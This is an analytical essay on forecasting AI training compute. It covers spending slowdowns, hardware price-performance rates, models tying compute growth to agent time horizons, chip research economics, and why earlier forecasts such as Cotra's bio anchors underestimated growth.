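A forecaster who expects spending to keep growing can mostly ignore the dispute about hardware. Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects spending growth to stop. He estimates that between 2022 and 2026 the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year and their cost about 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

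Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. By his estimate, each doubling would then take 3.7 times longer than before. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

This date is very sensitive to the hardware rate:

| Hardware rate per year | Years for another 2,000-fold increase | Year reached |
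|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34 | 2062 |
| 30% | 29 | 2057 |
| 40% | 23 | About 2050 |
| 49% | 19 | 2047 |

The forecast is also sensitive to the assumption that spending stays flat. If spending still grew 10 percent a year, compute would grow 1.54-fold a year at Nesov's hardware rate of 40 percent, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take less than 18 years.

A commenter replying to Nesov points out that AI progress lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would not expect progress to become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

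Spending growth can slow a great deal without stopping, which is a reason for some caution about predicting a limit to it. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a 2018 analysis by Carey, who extrapolated spending on the largest training runs until it reached 1 percent of US output. He expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years. The extremely fast growth of that period did stop soon afterwards, but compute then grew about fivefold a year, far above the hardware rate.

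Whitfill and colleagues ask how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the abilities of AI agents. They measure these abilities with the "time horizon" developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

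In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady exponential rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithmic progress therefore also depends on growth in compute, and it slows when that growth slows.

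Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that both compute and the time horizon had grown at constant rates. They also assume that training and experiments keep their shares of total compute. The result is a simple rule:

Growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.)

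To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5 that differ in training compute but use the same methods. The model predicts that the time horizon plotted against compute forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. A common slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and test, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. However, the test covers only two families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

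The forecast combines OpenAI's own spending projections with the assumption that FLOP per dollar continues to improve at its 2018–2025 rate. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the old pace until about 2028 and then slows. Agents then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

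OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so the model implies that with flat spending, the time horizon would double only as fast as computing per dollar. That would take 3.1 years if computing per dollar grew 25 percent a year, or 1.7 years if it grew 49 percent.

The dates in this forecast are already doubtful because the time horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The faster growth is also a problem for the model, which relies on constant growth. Unless research compute accelerated by a similar proportion, something else must have raised the time horizon.

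Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more for these forecasts than the exact hardware rate. If spending is flat and algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, effective compute grows a hundredfold in 3.5 years with hardware improving at 25 percent a year, and in 3.1 years at 49 percent. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If this ratio holds and compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, the same growth takes 10.6 years at 25 percent and 5.9 years at 49 percent, with spending still flat. The hardware rate therefore matters much more in a forecast that assumes experiments limit algorithmic progress.

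Researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, and a laboratory could keep hiring while its compute grew more slowly. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Their model does not include the possibility that AI systems take over the research and speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

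### Whether hardware progress depends on spending

All the flat-spending calculations above assume that chips keep improving at the usual rate even after spending on them stops growing. This is questionable because chip companies pay for research out of sales. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held for so long partly because companies kept increasing their research effort.

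Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. If research effort stayed constant, each doubling would take around 15 percent longer than the last. In Nesov's forecast, with computing per dollar initially growing 40 percent a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would then take about 50 years instead of 23.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* similarly argues that the cost of a leading chip factory, which has risen exponentially along with chip performance, can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. By the comment's estimate, factory spending would grow about six times more slowly if it stayed a stable share of the economy. If this spending caused the improvement in FLOP per dollar, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20, which is growth of 3.5 percent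 a year.

The condition in that argument probably holds only in part. Nvidia attributed most of its gains over a decade to number formats and chip design, and a much smaller share to manufacturing. Flat chip sales would also fund a high level of research, since sales have grown so much since 2022. That research takes years to produce better chips, so hardware could improve quickly for some time after spending levels off. One reply to Nesov predicts unusually large gains in computing per dollar before 2030 for this reason. These points make a sudden collapse in the hardware rate unlikely, but they don't justify holding the rate constant until 2050.

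The Direct Approach extrapolates hardware, spending and algorithms separately. Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness and warns that simple extrapolation can overstate the chance of especially long timelines. More elaborate models represent the economic processes behind these trends.

Spending also depends on hardware, because better hardware can make it profitable to spend more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses the size of its language model and the amount of training data to maximise profit. Better models attract more customers, but training and running them costs money. As long as data is plentiful, cheaper compute leads the company to train a larger model on more data, and its total spending rises.

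How fast profitable spending on training can grow depends on how customers value quality. Hao and Merrill assume that computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, which they treat as a reasonable default, profitable spending can grow at most 3 × 1.37 ≈ 4.1-fold a year. If the price rises in proportion to quality, the limit is 7.6-fold. If hardware stops improving, the two limits fall to 3-fold and 4.7-fold.

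Hao and Merrill's limit applies to spending in dollars, but they compare it with the fivefold growth in training FLOP and conclude that training is growing too fast in the default case. The matching figure is Epoch AI's 3.5-fold growth in training cost, which is below the default limit of 4.1. With this correction, the result depends on the hardware rate, because 3.5-fold growth in spending stays within the limit only if computing per dollar improves by at least 17 percent a year. The limit is only an upper bound, so spending within it may still be unprofitable. The model also assumes a company without competitors.

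The result changes when training data runs out, because the best model size then depends on the data and the training method. With a fixed amount of data and unchanged methods, the most profitable training compute would not grow, and cheaper compute would only make the same training run cheaper. Spending would fall by 20 percent a year at a hardware rate of 25 percent, and by 33 percent a year at a rate of 49 percent.

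### Falling margins and uneven progress

A slowdown in spending could also make hardware cheaper without any technical progress, because sellers with fewer customers may have to accept lower profits. By the estimates in the discussion of Nesov's forecast, this one-time gain equals about one to three years of progress at his rate of 40 percent a year.

Such a fall in margins would make the hardware rate hard to interpret. Suppose the technology improves 25 percent a year while falling margins alone double the computing a dollar buys over five years. Measured price-performance would grow 44 percent a year for those five years and 25 percent a year afterward. A forecaster who extrapolated the higher rate for another decade would predict about four times as much computing per dollar as would actually be available.

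One participant in the discussion estimates training compute without using prices, by multiplying the computing speed per area of silicon, the total area of AI chips produced and the share of them used in one training run. These factors now grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, so compute grows about 3.3-fold, close to Nesov's 3.55. In a slowdown, the participant expects production to grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per area 1.2-fold, while the share stops rising. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 23. This method needs an assumption about how many chips manufacturers would produce for customers whose budgets have stopped growing, but not one about margins.

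Uneven progress, such as the jump when Blackwell chips arrived, makes short forecasts less reliable. If computing per dollar doubles in a single jump every two years, a smooth trend of 41 percent a year can be wrong by up to a factor of two. The error doesn't accumulate, so a constant rate is adequate for a forecast over several chip generations. For the next year or two, the chips that developers have already ordered are a better guide.

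A constant rate can also hide a gradual slowdown. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions by superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, of the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The paper calculates a single doubling time from the median predictions for 2024 and 2050, and compares it with Cotra's doubling time for 2025 to 2100. Two endpoints can't show whether the forecasters expected steady progress or fast progress followed by stagnation.

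### What earlier forecasts got wrong

Hardware was not the main source of error in Cotra's forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports a comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans. The comparison covers spending, the price of compute, the length of training runs and other factors separately. Both Cotra's forecast and a later model by Davidson underestimated the annual growth in effective compute.

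Cotra's hardware rate of 32 percent a year is within the 30 to 40 percent range that fits recent generations of chips. Even if the true rate had been 49 percent, she would have underestimated computing per dollar by a factor of only 1.8 after five years. For algorithms, she assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which is a 3- to 6-fold improvement in five years. At the threefold yearly rate that comes from standard tests, it would be 243-fold. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because Cotra was forecasting progress towards transformative AI. But the difference is so large that a better hardware rate would have done little to correct her forecast.

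Future forecasts could make the opposite mistake if AI speeds up chip design. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system has already found improvements to circuits in production chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will accelerate hardware much, because even very capable AI researchers would face the same physical limits on energy efficiency. They are less certain about chip design. They credit designs that do more operations per transistor in each clock cycle with a gain of about 50 percent in the three years between the A100 and the H100.

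If AI doubled the pace of these design gains and changed nothing else, the annual improvement in computing per dollar would rise from 27 to about 45 percent. Over 15 years, hardware would then improve almost 300-fold instead of 38-fold. That would greatly change a forecast with flat spending, but it is still well short of the 100,000-fold cost reduction that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require.
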